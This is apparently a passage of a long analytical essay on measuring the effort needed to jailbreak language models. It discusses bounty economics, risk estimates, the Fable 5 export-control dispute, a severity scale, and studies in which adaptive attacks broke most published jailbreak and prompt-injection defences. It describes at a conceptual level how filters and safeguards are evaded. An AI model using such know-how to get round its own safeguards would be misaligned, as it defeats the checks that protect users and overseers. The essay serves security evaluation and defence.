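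Published knowledge can similarly reduce the time an attacker needs. If the team had published its seven-hour jailbreak before the developer fixed it, the next attacker might have needed only minutes. The figure therefore measures the first discoverer's effort. Anthropic's framework for rating jailbreaks has a separate factor, "discoverability", for how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. It also considers how much human work it takes to turn the jailbreak into a real attack, which the time to jailbreak doesn't include.

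Access and help can shorten the search for a jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues described the defences to their red-teamers and, for most of the programme, told them which answers had passed and let them try once more. Someone attacking a commercial service gets no such help and may lose their account.

Rewards affect both how hard people try and when they stop. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in the first bounty, about $20 per estimated hour, and participants earned nothing for most of those hours. Experts who can charge far more may not have taken part. Sharma and colleagues note that participants could collect a reward once they got half the detail an unprotected model would give, and might have found stronger attacks if the bounty had paid them to continue.

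Counting hours only until the first success also gives little information about the quality of the answers. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older filters and measured how they affected Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions. The score fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. An attacker who wanted accurate answers might have had to keep searching for a better jailbreak.

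### Three thousand hours from a crowd and seven from a team

A model in which 300 beginners find no universal jailbreak after ten hours each may be no harder to break than one that an expert team breaks in seven hours, even though it withstood more than 400 times as many hours of attack. Both results could easily come from the same model. If beginners find a universal jailbreak once in 10,000 hours on average, 3,000 hours of their work will produce none 74% of the time. If the expert team needs seven hours on average, it will succeed within seven hours 63% of the time.

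This calculation assumes that every hour is equally productive, so it overstates how much a large group accomplishes. Many people start with the same well-known tricks. If each beginner spends the first three hours on them, the group uses 900 hours to learn what one person could have learned in three.

Some attacks also take a long period of learning before they have any chance of success. Suppose a person must study a filter for 20 hours before they can find its weakness. Ten people who work for 300 hours each might find it, but 300 or even 3,000 people who each stop after 10 hours will not.

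The 183 active participants in the first bounty spent an average of about 26 hours each, and the 339 people in the public challenge averaged about 11. Individual finds in Anthropic's later tests took about 27, 30 and 100 hours. Time spent varied widely between people, but many participants probably stopped before they could have found anything similar.

One advantage of a crowd is that it may include someone exceptional. Only about a quarter of the red-teamers in Gray Swan's contests ever broke a model, and only four participants in Anthropic's public challenge answered every question. An organiser who doesn't know in advance who the best attackers are can find them by inviting hundreds of people. The useful figure is then how long the winner took, because another attacker with the same skill would need only that long. Dividing 3,700 hours by one universal jailbreak gives the total effort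 spent in the contest.

Adding up hours can also make a well-tested system look stronger than a better one with less testing. For each of four tests, the last column of the table gives the lowest average number of hours per universal jailbreak that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence. The calculation uses the rule of three, or its equivalent for one success, and assumes that every hour has the same chance of success.

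| Test | Total hours | Universal jailbreaks | Lower limit on average hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype classifiers, bounty | 4,720 | 0 | about 1,570 |
| Public challenge, 2025 | 3,700 | 1 | about 780 |
| Final design of Cunningham and colleagues | 1,736 | 0 | about 580 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Trajectory Labs | 74 | 0 | about 25 |

The order reflects how much each system was tested and is almost no evidence of how strong the systems are. Trajectory Labs' 74 hours may well have been a harder test than several hundred hours of a public contest, but nobody has measured how the two compare. One way to do so would be to give both groups the same model and record each person's experience, tools and hours, including the hours of everyone who gave up.

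## What effort means for attackers of released systems

Red-team hours measure how hard a model is to break in a test. Whether that difficulty stops anyone after release depends on what an attacker would gain and what happens to them while they try.

Schechter (2002) raised the same issue about ordinary software in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, which defined a system's *cost to break* as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. A system that costs at least $1,000 to break may be strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants money, but a footnote adds that this holds only if the thief cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts. A universal jailbreak fails that condition because its value lies in reuse.

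Schechter proposed using rewards to measure a system's cost to break. A company that pays $5,000 for a working exploit learns that the cost is at most $5,000, since a criminal could have bought the exploit for the same price. To get a lower bound, the company has to reward every new vulnerability, repair each one, and wait until the reports stop. The lower bound assumes that skilled people would rather sell to the company than keep what they find. It also assumes that repairs use up the supply of vulnerabilities, which is doubtful for a language model, since most of Hughes and colleagues' successful prompts worked by chance.

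Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, calculated what a reusable exploit is worth to a thief who robs one victim after another. In slightly different notation, its value is

E = [(1 − f)L − cF]/d,

where L is the loot from a successful theft, f is the chance that a theft fails, c is the chance of conviction, and F is the punishment expressed in dollars. The last term, d, is the chance that a single use exposes the method and leads the defenders to patch it.

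Suppose the loot is $1,000, one theft in five fails, and each theft carries a 1% chance of a punishment equivalent to $20,000. Each theft is then worth $800 − $200 = $600 on average. If d is 5%, the thief can expect 20 thefts before a patch, and the exploit is worth $12,000. If the defenders double d to 10%, it is worth $6,000. A system that costs $10,000 to break would be worth attacking only in the first case, though it is equally hard to break in both.

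The formula fits terrorists poorly, and someone who wants help with a biological weapon is more like a terrorist than a thief. Schechter and Smith point out that terrorists benefit from damage even if they get no loot, and probably believe they have less to lose if caught.

### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote one for a hypothetical developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. They use time, rather than money, to measure how much effort an attacker is willing to make. A novice in their example has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

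A red team tries to get the model to answer a set of harmful requests that experts consider representative. For each member, the developer tracks the number of requests answered against the time spent evading the safeguards. This is more informative than the time to first success because it also shows how long the tenth or fiftieth answer takes.

Experts separately estimate how many people make an attempt each year, how long they persist, and how their chance of success would grow if the model had no safeguards. In the calculation, safeguards simply delay the attacker. If a novice makes Q requests a day, and evading the safeguards for r requests takes E(r) days in total, then

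p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q),

where p_pre and p_post are the chances of success after a given number of days, without and with safeguards.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a novice needs 60 answers, makes two requests a day, and then has a 10% chance of success. Without safeguards, getting the answers takes 30 days. If safeguards add a day of jailbreaking per answer, it takes 90. Suppose also that novices make ten attempts a year, of which 40% last at least 30 days and 5% last at least 90. The unprotected model would lead to 10 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4 successful attacks a year, and the protected one to 0.05. If novices would carry out 0.02 successful attacks a year without an AI model, the protected model adds 0.03. The developer multiplies this increase by the expected damage per attack and compares the result with a limit set in advance.

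### What bans and patches add

Constantly banning red-teamers would waste their time, so Clymer and colleagues measure the effect of bans separately. During the main test, the developer tells red-teamers when they would have been banned and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A second team estimates the penalty by trying to open new accounts despite identity checks, and experts adjust it for illegal methods that this team cannot try. If a red-teamer finds a jailbreak in seven hours but would have lost 20 accounts, and each new account takes two hours to get, the recorded time is 47 hours.

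Bans can raise the price of an automated search even more. Suppose an attacker needs 1,000 tries at 10 cents each, or $100. The developer's filter flags half the tries, and the developer bans an account after its fifth flag, so each account lasts about ten tries and the attacker needs about 100 accounts. If each account costs $50, the search costs $5,100, or 51 times as much for the same number of tries against the same model.

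The increase depends on how many tries the filter flags. If it flags only one in ten, an account lasts about 50 tries and the total falls to $1,100. An attacker can also practise on a downloaded model, where nobody is watching, and try only the most promising prompts on the commercial service. If ten tries are then enough, the attacker needs only one account.

Fast patching makes each jailbreak less useful. The hypothetical developer retrains its models every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, and experts judge that a novice benefits from at most three answers a day. A novice who needs 60 answers would need about 20 different jailbreaks. At seven hours each, they would take 140 hours of work instead of seven. However, the developer can patch only jailbreaks that a filter has flagged or that someone has reported or published, so one that goes undetected could supply all 60 answers.

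Clymer and colleagues also simulated a sudden failure, in which a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because novices still needed weeks or months to use the answers. A developer who promised to respond within one month would have time to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. The argument fails if a jailbreak lets someone cause great harm within days, a case they leave as an open problem.

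They call their calculation a toy model with very uncertain inputs. It assumes that releasing a jailbreak does not change the number of attempts, which seems unlikely if the jailbreak gets much publicity. The safety case also covers only novices, so it would need different estimates for a criminal group or a government. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is similarly cautious, stating that red-teaming can measure how hard a dangerous capability is to reach but that relating this to overall risk needs more research.

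### Why the price falls after release

The person who misuses a jailbreak need not be the person who found it. If one enthusiast spends $10,000 worth of time on a universal jailbreak and posts it online, a thousand other people can use it with almost no effort. Some of the jailbreaks in FAR.AI's tests used parts from public forums and code repositories. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a person could find these parts in about fifteen minutes. Clymer and colleagues therefore want red teams to keep working after release, with permission to search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as an attacker could.

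An attacker can also move to a weaker model, and FAR.AI's estimated prices for breaking different models varied more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI describes this as a race, in which the attacker may give up or be caught before reaching a weak enough model. A developer who makes its model ten times as expensive to break may therefore only redirect attackers, unless that model can do something dangerous that models cheaper to break cannot.

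Open-weight models, which anyone can download, remove most of the remaining obstacles for attackers, because the developer cannot enforce safeguards on them or ban their users. In Schechter and Smith's formula, d is close to zero for these models, and a working method keeps its value for as long as the model is useful. The safeguards on a well-defended commercial model therefore protect only until an open model can do the same things.

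### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government entered a dispute over these questions. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, put both models under export controls. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the order covered every location outside the United States and all foreign nationals inside it. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

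The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the jailbreak to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including other companies' models. In his letter, which Freifeld and Shepardson of Reuters saw, Lutnick said the reason for the order was a risk that the models could be used by military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern.

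Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), writing that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak", which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had seen the technique reveal a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also argued that withdrawing models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every model.

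A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in addressing the vulnerabilities, Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, and that the administration attributed the jailbreak report to a "highly credible trusted partner".

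The most detailed outside account of the research is Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by the firm's founder, Katie Moussouris, who has run several large programmes for reporting software flaws. Anthropic had shown her the paper, and she believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but did repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the repairs into scripts for testing the patches. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, not a jailbreak. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

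Dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the controls. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they wrote that other commercial and open models could reproduce the results. But Moussouris notes that her colleagues had not yet read the paper, so their letter is weaker evidence than the tests that followed.

Anthropic described those tests in *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June 2026. Three less capable models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail missing from the first statement. All eight other models that Anthropic named, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

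These results suggest that the reported outputs gave attackers very little they could not get elsewhere. The effort a jailbreak takes hardly matters if a weaker model provides the same help without that effort. But Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, and the comparison covers only the outputs in the report. The researchers used code with known or planted flaws, so reproducing their results with weaker models could not show whether the same technique would also have led Fable 5 to find flaws that weaker models cannot find.

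According to CNAS's summary of Anthropic's launch documents, the UK AI Security Institute also broke Fable 5's safeguards, developing a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extending it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic nevertheless maintained on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours, so it presumably judged the institute's method too narrow to count. Anthropic said it aimed to make universal jailbreaks very hard to develop and to catch any successful attacks through monitoring. It keeps customers' data for 30 days so that its staff can investigate attacks afterwards.

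The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model worse for defenders. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that the Commerce Department had reassessed the risk of the models reaching the wrong users. Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks and to work with the government on later releases, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reported that by September the Commerce Secretary said he trusted the company because "They've done what we asked." The government could have lifted the controls because of the new filter, the new commitments or a lower estimate of the danger,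 so its decision does not show how serious the original finding was.

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of a common scale. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it drafted a scale for hacking-related jailbreaks that runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). To rate a jailbreak, Anthropic adds up its scores on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
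|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Output at expert level, or a large saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

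The last two axes measure effort. A secret jailbreak that took months to find scores zero for discoverability, but would get the full score the day someone published it, with no change to the model.

Capability gain can also change. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

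If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find. On Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the technique would have received that rating. An official who thought it could reach Fable 5's stronger abilities would have disputed the capability score. Using the scale would not have resolved the dispute, but it would have made clear that the right experiment was to compare the jailbroken model with the best freely available alternative on equally hard targets.

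CNAS proposes that US government agencies run such experiments themselves. The CNAS scale includes diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak) and depth (whether it works only in single exchanges or also in long agent tasks). Testing by someone other than the developer would make the scores more credible, because a developer has a strong incentive to give low scores to jailbreaks of its own model.

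### Attempts that nobody counts

Reported jailbreaks of a released model set an upper limit on the effort needed to break it, but a lack of reports sets no useful lower limit. People who fail rarely announce it, so nobody knows how many tried. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how exposed the model is, since two published jailbreaks could be the result of ten attempts or ten thousand.

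Successful attackers also have a reason to use a valuable jailbreak sparingly and tell nobody about it, because in Schechter and Smith's formula a method loses value as its chance of exposure rises. Researchers and hobbyists are more likely to disclose their jailbreaks, since publishing earns them a reputation or a reward. Reported jailbreaks may therefore be a poor sample of the ones that criminals or governments hold.

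Developers can see more than the public, but their counts of harmful exchanges depend partly on the same filters that attackers are trying to evade. A filter that misses a harmful exchange neither blocks nor counts it. If the developer has kept the data, staff can search for earlier uses of a technique once someone reveals it. The developer has no records of how people use a downloaded model.

The absence of a disaster is weak evidence too. In the earlier example, the protected model led to 0.05 successful attacks a year and the unprotected one to 0.4. If successful attacks occur independently at those rates, the chance of a year without one is about 95% with safeguards and 67% without them. One such year should therefore raise the odds that the safeguards work by a factor of only about 1.4. Five such years would raise them less than sixfold, and by then the model, its safeguards and the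 attackers' tools would all have changed.

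## Systems that resisted for a time and then broke

If nobody has jailbroken a model, it may be strong, or attackers may not have thought of the right method yet. Engineers have faced the same uncertainty about image classifiers, operating systems and ciphers. Many of those cases are old enough to show how well early failed attacks predicted later security.

### Defences that only hindered the usual search

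Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences for image classifiers from one leading conference. These were all the defences there whose inventors claimed they could withstand an attacker with full access to the network, except for two that came with mathematical proofs.

Such an attacker normally uses gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's error. Seven of the nine defences worked mainly by making those gradients useless. Some added a step that has no useful gradient, such as rounding the pixel values. Others altered each image at random, or passed it through so many stages of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. Images that the network would misclassify still existed close to the originals, but the standard search no longer found them.

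Athalye and colleagues adapted the search to each defence. They approximated missing gradients, averaged over the random alterations, and rewrote the long computations in a form that gave usable gradients. Used on their own, six of the seven defences then classified fewer than 10% of attacked images correctly, and the seventh classified 55% correctly. The standard attack's earlier failure against these seven had therefore been almost no evidence that they were robust.

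The other two defences used adversarial training, and the better of them held up against the new attacks. It still classified 47% of attacked images correctly when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 3% of its range, which was consistent with its inventors' claims. They had generated fresh attacks throughout training, and the defence protected mainly against that kind of change.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs that a defence is only hindering the search for failures. For example, a crude attack may beat a sophisticated one, or random sampling may find failures that the gradient attack misses. They warned that the list might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers began to treat a defence with none of the signs as sound, although the absence of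 the signs does not establish this. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) calls it "nontrivial" to tell whether a defence has removed failures or only made them harder to find.

A defence that only hinders the search does raise attacker effort, but mostly just until somebody publishes the adapted attack.

### Twelve defences for language models

Something similar happened with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider hides in a web page, email or other text to redirect a model working for someone else. Most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero, but tests of such defences typically used a fixed list of old attacks or general-purpose automated attacks with small budgets.

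For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose whichever of their adaptive attacks seemed most likely to work.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective instruction chosen by an automated search | 98% |
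| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | all cases tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate filter flags suspicious text | above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate filter flags suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret word | all cases tested |
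| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 95% |

On a standard set of static attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The figure for MELON is for an attacker who knows how the defence works. An attacker without that knowledge succeeded 76% of the time.

More than 500 people also took part in an online contest against some of the defences. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. On a selected set of cases, the contestants collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. This comparison favours the humans because it pools the attempts of hundreds of people. In 2026, an automated search broke classifiers that had withstood thousands of hours of human attack. A developer would be unwise to trust a defence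 that has withstood only one kind of attacker.

These results fit Yudkowsky's expectation that a new defence works until somebody builds a search aimed at it. They also fit his doubts about combining defences, since the attacks still worked when Nasr and colleagues combined several filters. The results for the three training-based defences count against Pope's expectation that training on known failures also removes unknown ones. However, Nasr and colleagues compare these defences to training on a fixed set of weak attacks. The adversarial training that held up in 2018 used attacks that changed along with the network.

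The study reveals little about attacker effort because Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and tested only whether each defence could be broken. They would not call a defence truly secure if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in 24 hours. But a defence that turns a one-query attack into a day's work on a cluster still increases the effort required considerably, at least until someone shares the working attack. The automated attack on the filters also had access to their confidence scores, which a commercial service could hide.

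A failed attack is better evidence that a defence is strong the more often the same attack would have broken a weak one. Suppose that half of all new defences are weak, and that no attack breaks the strong ones. If an attack breaks one in ten weak defences, its failure raises the chance that a defence is strong from 50% to about 53%. If it breaks nine in ten, its failure raises the chance to about 91%. Most of the defences in these two studies were evidently first tested with attacks closer to the one-in-ten kind.

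Re-tests can exaggerate how often defences fail, because researchers may pick the ones they expect to break. This is more of a concern with the 12 language-model defences, which Nasr and colleagues selected to cover a range of techniques, than with the 2018 study, which covered nearly every eligible defence at one conference and found that seven of the nine failed at least partly.

### Whether old software runs out of flaws

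If a program has a limited stock of flaws and its developers fix each one found, new reports should become rarer as the program ages. But Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods. A constant rate would suggest that the searching had hardly reduced the stock.

Ozment and Schechter responded in 2006 with *Milk or Wine*, a study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years and traced each one to the version that introduced it. They found that 62% had been in the code since before the study began. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, and one statistical model suggested that people had found about two thirds of the old flaws. But progress was slow, since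 half of those that were found took more than two and a half years to surface.

Fewer people looking for flaws could also explain the decline. Ozment and Schechter point out that vulnerability reports do not record how many people examined the code, how long they spent or how skilled they were. Their data therefore show fewer discoveries per year, but not how much effort each one took.

Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?* They found that both became more secure, although newer developers did not necessarily write safer code. But *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution*, published in XRDS, found no significant overall trend across projects, with strong increases in some and strong decreases in others.

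### Why a search goes quiet

Fuzzing is a common way to find flaws in a program by feeding it huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Using data from almost 300 programs, Böhme and Falk (2020) found in *Fuzzing* that doubling the number of machines finds the same flaws in half the time, but that the number of machines needed grows exponentially with each additional flaw. If each new flaw takes twice as many machines as the last, finding ten more takes 1,024 times as many.

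The explanation resembles the one for repeated jailbreak attempts, where a mixture of easy and hard requests makes success grow slowly. If a fuzzer triggers flaw i with probability pᵢ per input, the expected number of flaws found after n inputs is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ].

A search tends to find a flaw once the number of machines reaches about 1/pᵢ, where pᵢ is the chance that a single machine finds that flaw in the time allowed. In one simulation, Böhme and Falk used 1,000 flaws, with pᵢ ranging from near certainty down to about 1 in 4 billion. They spread these chances evenly over 32 halvings, so each doubling of the number of machines brings about 31 more flaws within reach. After 16 doublings, to 65,536 machines, the search has found only about half of the flaws.

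A fuzzing team that has found nothing new for a month may therefore still have missed many flaws that are too rare for its machines to reach. The calculation also assumes that the team keeps using the same fuzzer. Böhme and Falk quote the researcher Cornelius Aschermann, who noted that the difficulty of finding a flaw is not fixed, because better ways of generating inputs can cut the effort by orders of magnitude.

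### What AI found in heavily tested code

In April 2026, Anthropic researchers described a flaw in OpenBSD that they had found by searching old code with a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). The flaw would let an attacker crash a machine remotely. It was in a feature that dated from 1998, so it had been present for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, and for another 20 years after that.

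The search took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but the cost of the whole search is a better measure of the effort because the researchers could not have known in advance which run would succeed. If there were 40 findings in all, each cost less than $500 on average.

The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that is among the most thoroughly tested programs in the world. The flaw appears only when a single video frame has tens of thousands of sections, while real videos use a handful. Fuzzing, which here means making random changes to ordinary videos, would almost never produce such a frame, so millions of runs were very weak evidence that the flaw was absent. A model can find the flaw by reading the code, without having to produce the frame by chance.

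The fuzzing had still been useful, because years of searching had removed most of the bugs that older methods could find. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues write that nearly all the trivial bugs in such programs are gone because people have examined the code so often.

In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 tried several hundred times to turn known flaws in Firefox into working attacks and succeeded twice. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a later model, Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. A month before, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Anyone who had concluded from Opus 4.6's failures that the flaws were hard to exploit would have been wrong within weeks.

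In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Epoch AI compiled records of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations, and the monthly count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software, so higher spending may explain much of the increase. A startup also claimed that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

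Curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, supports this caution. Mythos Preview had found only one minor vulnerability in it, along with four false alarms, and Epoch AI inferred that earlier AI tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview could have found there. But in October, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), described a large volume of good-quality reports that was not slowing down in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. Many may not concern serious flaws, since Stenberg considers AI great at finding bugs but weak at judging which ones matter for security. Stenberg also receives duplicates, because several people run the same tools. These people are likely to miss the same flaws, so their agreement is poor evidence that no others remain.

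The Linux kernel, the core of another widely used operating system, had a similar surge in reported flaws. Its maintainers described themselves as "completely overwhelmed", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that OpenAI used one of its models to find and patch nearly 1,000 security problems in the kernel, although people were already publicly discussing a third of them. In a Google analysis that Kovacs (2026) described in *Google*, flaws found by AI were more likely than other flaws to let an attacker run code on a machine remotely. The kernel did not become much less secure in a few months, so the sudden rise in reports mostly reflects a change in how people search for flaws.

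### Decades of failed attacks on ciphers

Cryptographers rely heavily on failed attacks as evidence that a cipher is secure, and they have better reasons to do so than most. Designers normally publish the whole algorithm and keep only the key secret, so attackers don't fail because they don't know the design. Any method that beats trying every key counts as a theoretical break, even if it is far too slow to use, so researchers have a reason to publish small advances years before anyone is in danger. They also attack weakened versions of a cipher, with fewer rounds of scrambling, to see how large a margin the full version has. Because the algorithm stays the same, every failed attempt adds to the evidence about the same cipher.

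A simple calculation gives a rough idea of what such a record is worth. Suppose that researchers have a constant but unknown chance of finding a break each year, and that every possible rate of discovery seemed equally likely beforehand. After T years without a break, the chance of another t years without one is

T/(T + t).

A system that has withstood attack for 40 years has about a 98% chance of lasting another year and an 80% chance of lasting another ten. By the same formula, a model that has withstood 74 hours of attack has only an even chance of withstanding another 74.

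The formula assumes that the amount and quality of searching stay the same. A long record can quickly lose its value when the search improves. For example, if AI allows researchers to do a hundred years' worth of searching in one year (an invented figure), the chance that a 40-year-old system survives that year is 40/140, or about 29%.

The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 are a real example of this pattern. The two companies made their discoveries separately in recent months, which favors better search methods over luck as the explanation, although they did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. They withheld their methods, the exact timing and the names of the algorithms, so outsiders cannot calculate how much effort an attack would now take.

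Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe the week before the announcement as one of conflicting warnings. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the announcement as a strong sign that encryption was not about to collapse in general. Both companies are still replacing the cryptography in their own systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

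The replacements are NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the new findings do not affect these standards, which rest on different mathematical principles. But a similar search aimed at the new standards might still find weaknesses in them. NIST published the first of them only in 2024, so as finished standards they have a much shorter track record than the systems they replace.

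### What held, and how trained models differ

The adversarially trained classifier and the best ciphers came with precise claims. The classifier's inventors specified how much an attacker could change each pixel and how often the network would still be right. A cipher's designers specify how many operations a break should take. Other researchers could then design attacks on each system to try to refute those figures.

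The classifier's inventors had also reported many failures. An attack that succeeds about half the time is working, so a later attack that does no better is meaningful evidence about the defence. A success rate near zero might mean that the defence is strong or that the attack is broken, and in these studies the attack was usually broken.

The post-quantum standards were unaffected because they used different mathematics from the weakened systems. A developer could in principle get similar protection by combining safeguards that fail for unrelated reasons. This is difficult when a filter is also a language model, since it may share some weaknesses with the model it protects.

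Trained models also lack an exact specification. Everyone would agree on whether a cipher had been broken, and when a program crashes, software can confirm the flaw automatically. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues say they sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found by Opus 4.6, all of which proved real. A jailbreak is harder to confirm, as Anthropic's disagreement with its testers over Claude Fable 5.1 showed.

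A failed attack on a language model is also only indirect evidence about its retrained successor, because retraining can change any of the weights. In the Tulu 3 experiments, later stages of training even made a template attack easier. A developer may replace a model within months, whereas at least 61% of OpenBSD's code was unchanged after seven and a half years, so old searches for vulnerabilities still gave some information about the current version.

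A developer can retrain a model against a new attack in days, whereas replacing an encryption standard takes years. But a fix to ordinary software usually removes a flaw for good, so the number of flaws in a program can shrink. Blocking the jailbreak prompts that have succeeded so far does much less to reduce the number that would still work.

Cryptographers can prepare for faster attackers by lengthening the key, which multiplies the work of trying every key by a known amount. Developers of language models cannot do the same with safety training, because nobody knows how much effort a given amount of extra training adds against an attack that does not exist yet. They can, however, keep the tests that found nothing and repeat them whenever a stronger attacking model appears, as Anthropic did with Firefox. If the new attacker succeeds on an unchanged model where the old one failed, the earlier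 test found nothing because its search was too weak.

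## Which results would show that few failures exist

Even if a stronger attacker fails, the developer can't tell whether the model has few failures or every attacker so far has looked in the wrong places.

Security researchers have had the same argument about ordinary software. In *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2014) asked whether flaws are sparse or plentiful. If they are sparse, people can find and fix most of them, so every repair helps. Schneier thought they were plentiful, in which case fixing one hardly affects an attacker's chance of finding another, and American and Chinese spies searching the same program will mostly find different flaws.

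According to Isegoria's *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik* (2014), Dan Geer, then head of information security at the CIA's venture capital arm, wanted the US government to buy up unknown software flaws and disclose them to the software's makers. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) quotes Geer's belief that flaws are "scarce enough" for this to work, and Schneier's view that they are plentiful but unevenly distributed, so that removing the easy ones still helps a lot. It concludes that modern software always has more flaws to find. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) proposes as a compromise that flaws are sparse in one heavily studied program, such as the Chrome browser, but endless across all the world's software.

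These positions predict different results from further testing, and researchers can check most of the predictions on a language model.

### Overlap between independent teams

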